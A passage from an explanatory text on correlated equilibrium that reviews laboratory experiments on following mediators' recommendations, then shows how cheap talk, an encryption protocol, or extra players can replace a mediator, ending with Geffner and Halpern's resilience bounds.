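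Forges and Ray report that in Duffy, Lai and Lim's *Coordination via correlation* (2017), more subjects coordinated when the messages named moves than when they were codes, especially when partners changed between rounds. The theory does not predict this difference, because by the canonical representation a code that the players know how to interpret is as good as a recommendation.

People also appear reluctant to hand over their choice in advance, as a coarse correlated equilibrium requires. Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020), in *Nash versus coarse correlation*, offered pairs of subjects a device much like the one in Moulin and Vial's example. Fewer than 10% of pairs accepted it, according to Forges and Ray, although about 70% of subjects accepted a lottery with the same prizes when they chose individually. This difference suggests that the other player's involvement, rather than the risk,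 put subjects off.

Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) designed recommendations to maximise a group's welfare and tested them online with 2,600 subjects. The policy did no better than giving everyone full information, even when individual and group interests coincided, because too few subjects followed the recommendations.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments tests the distinctive feature of the normal-form definition in a game tree, which is that players hear their whole plan before the first move. There appears to be no published experiment in which players of a game with several stages were privately recommended whole plans drawn from a correlated distribution, and Forges and Ray's survey describes none.

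The closest experiment is *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019), which studied communication in which one player has information that another needs. When the players communicated directly, senders drifted towards sending the same message whatever they knew. With a mediator, senders tended to send different messages for different information, and payoffs were moderately higher. However, this mediator passes on reports rather than giving players plans to follow.

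The entry game with Out paying 13.5 and a coin toss between (X, Y) and (Y, X) would provide a simple test of whether the timing of advice matters. Some subjects would hear their whole plan at the start, while others would hear only "In" and learn the rest after entering. Player 1 should choose Out half the time in the first group and always enter in the second. Both groups' recommendations would come from the same distribution, so any difference in behavior would come from the timing. Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence that players obey the mediator comes from games in which no player has a later move.

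### What two players can do by talking

Players can sometimes replace the mediator by talking before the game. This is called cheap talk, because it is free and binds nobody. In the earliest correlation experiment that Forges and Ray discuss, by Moreno and Wooders in 1998, three players each chose heads or tails. Players 1 and 2 each won 1 from player 3 if all three choices matched, and each lost 1 to player 3 otherwise. If everyone tosses a separate coin, players 1 and 2 win a quarter of the time. But subjects could send private messages first, and if players 1 and 2 secretly agree on a random choice, they win half the time. Their choices were highly correlated, and the results clearly rejected Nash equilibrium.

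Two players who don't need to keep the result secret from anyone can toss a fair coin by talking. Each names 0 or 1 at the same time. If the numbers match, they play (X, Y), and otherwise (Y, X). As long as one of them picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, the result is fair whatever the other does. This is enough for the coin toss in the entry game with *w* = 10. The players must speak simultaneously because otherwise the second speaker could choose the outcome.

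Ordinary talk between two players cannot go beyond such lotteries. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ stand for all the private random draws that the players make, and let *m* be the full record of the conversation. Each message depends only on the speaker's own draws and on what both have already heard. Learning a message therefore rules out some values of the speaker's draws but creates no link between the two players' draws, so

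$$\Pr(r_1,r_2\mid m)=\Pr(r_1\mid m)\,\Pr(r_2\mid m).$$

After the conversation, both players know *m*, and their plans are independent given *m*. They are in the same position as players who have heard a public announcement, so they must play a Nash equilibrium.

In the entry game with *w* = 12, the distribution that puts equal probability on (X, Y), (Y, X) and (Y, Y) is an NFCE and gives each player a payoff of 14. Player 2 gets 11, 12 or 13.25 in the game's Nash equilibria, so ordinary talk cannot give them more than 13.25.

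### Replacing the mediator with encryption

In 2000, the cryptographers Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin showed how two players can get around this limit. Their protocol uses an encryption scheme in which anyone can encrypt a number, but only player 1 can decrypt it. Encrypting the same number twice gives two different-looking results. Even someone who can't read an encrypted number can add another number to it, or disguise it so that nobody can recognise it.

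This example uses the distribution for *w* = 12, with 1 for X and 2 for Y, and omits player 1's "In", which never changes. For simplicity, sums keep only their last digit, so 7 + 5 is 2. Real schemes use the same kind of arithmetic with enormous numbers.

1. The players write down the public list of joint plans: (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2).
2. Player 1 secretly shuffles the list, encrypts all six numbers separately and sends them to player 2, still in pairs.
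3. Player 2 picks a pair at random without being able to read it. Suppose it is (2, 1). Player 2 disguises the first number, adds a secret random digit, say 7, to the second, and disguises that too. Player 2 then sends both back.
4. Player 1 decrypts them and finds 2 and 8. The 2 is player 1's recommendation, In-then-Y.
5. Player 1 sends the 8 to player 2, who subtracts 7 and gets 1, the recommendation X.

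Player 1 cannot tell which pair came back, because player 2 disguised it. Player 1 learns nothing from the 8 either, because player 2's random digit makes every value equally likely whether the recommendation was X or Y. Player 1 therefore knows only "In, then Y" and considers X and Y equally likely for player 2, just as with a mediator. Player 2 never sees player 1's number unencrypted. Neither player can influence the draw, because player 1 shuffles the list and player 2 chooses from it blindly.

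If the probabilities are unequal, the players can repeat lines. With *p* = 1/4, the list would contain (2, 2) twice. The list needs at least one line for every joint plan in the support, so this method is impractical for an equilibrium like the one with a billion joint plans. If such a distribution has a short description, the players could instead use secure multiparty computation, a general technique for computing a result together while revealing nothing about each person's input beyond what the result implies.

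### Cheats and punishments

A dishonest player 1 could encrypt a different list or report the wrong number in step 5. A dishonest player 2 could send back player 1's number in the second position, with the random digit added, and so learn player 1's recommendation. To prevent this, each player attaches to every message a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the other player that the sender followed the rules but reveals nothing else.

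These proofs expose cheating but can't stop a player from quitting the conversation. Player 1 learns a recommendation before player 2 does and might quit if it is unfavorable, so the players need a punishment for quitting. If player 1 quits, player 2 plays X, and player 1 can then get at most 12, by staying out. Continuing is worth 12.5 to player 1 even after the less attractive recommendation, In-then-Y. If player 2 quits, player 1 enters and plays X, which leaves player 2 with at most 11.

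Two players can always find a strong enough punishment. Let $\beta_s$ be what a player believes about the other's plan after hearing the recommendation *s*. Obeying is a best reply to this belief, so

$$U(s,\beta_s)=\max_{s'}U(s',\beta_s)\ \ge\ \min_{\beta}\max_{s'}U(s',\beta).$$

The right side is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold this player. Nobody gains by quitting and being held to that payoff, whatever recommendation they have heard. In the entry game, both punishments are also part of Nash equilibria, so the punisher is willing to carry them out, but in other games they may be empty threats.

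The protocol also depends on limits to what players can compute. The record of the conversation contains all the encrypted numbers, so a player 2 with unlimited computing power could decrypt them and learn player 1's plan. The argument about independent draws would still hold for such a player. Encryption works because decrypting the numbers without the key would take too long, and they only have to stay secret until the game ends. Since a player could always guess the key, the result is an approximate equilibrium, in which a player can gain at most a negligible amount by deviating.

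The whole conversation takes place before the first move, which fits the definition of the NFCE. But players who can talk before the game may also be able to talk during it, and so reach outcomes that are impossible under any NFCE.

### More players instead of encryption

Extra players can do the work of encryption if pairs of them can talk privately. Suppose players 3 and 4 help players 1 and 2 to draw from the same list of three joint plans:

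1. Player 3 shuffles the list and replaces each of the six entries with a different code word.
2. Player 3 gives player 4 the coded list. Player 3 also tells player 1 what the code words in player 1's column mean, and does the same for player 2.
3. Player 4 picks a line at random and privately tells players 1 and 2 their own code words from it.

Player 3 knows the code but not the line, and player 4 knows the line but not the code. Players 1 and 2 can each decode only their own word, so nobody learns the whole joint plan, however powerful their computer.

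This works only if the helpers are honest and do not share information with each other. A complete protocol must also give players 3 and 4 their own recommendations and handle lies, for instance by having several players pass on the same information. With four players, each player can check one liar's report against those of two others, but with three, a player has only two reports to compare and may be unable to tell which is the lie if they conflict.

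According to *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, by Geffner and Halpern, Françoise Forges and Imre Bárány showed in the early 1990s that four or more players can replace a mediator by talking, so that the conversation and the play after it form a Nash equilibrium. Three players cannot achieve some mediated equilibria this way. Elchanan Ben-Porath claimed in 2003 that three were enough if the players could punish a cheat, but the proof contained a serious error, and the corrected version needs four.

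Nash equilibrium permits empty threats within the conversation, so game theorists also asked when talk can replace a mediator in a sequential equilibrium. Dino Gerardi proved in 2004 that five players are enough. Geffner and Halpern reduce this to four, which is the best possible, and extend the result to coalitions. They prove that if *n* > 3*k*, *n* players can replace the mediator in any *k*-resilient sequential equilibrium, meaning one in which no group of up to *k* players can gain by deviating together. For coalitions of up to two players, the condition requires at least seven players in the game.

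That result assumes that messages arrive in regular rounds. If messages can take arbitrarily long, a player who cheats by staying silent looks the same as one whose message is late. The condition then becomes *n* > 4*k*, so guarding against any pair of conspirators requires at least nine players. This bound also cannot be improved.

The difficult part of the proof is deciding what players should believe after receiving a message that nobody was supposed to send. Geffner and Halpern use beliefs they call paranoid. Members of a coalition who receive such a message assume that the other players have lied only to them and are still honest with one another. The coalition then believes it cannot stop the others from playing their part of the equilibrium, so it has no reason to abandon its own.

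For games in which all players move once, simultaneously, the outcomes they can reach through such conversation are exactly the *k*-resilient correlated equilibria. Applied to the normal form of a game tree, the theorem covers the case where each player commits to a complete plan when the conversation ends. It guarantees sequential rationality during the conversation but not in the later moves of the tree, so empty threats can survive there.
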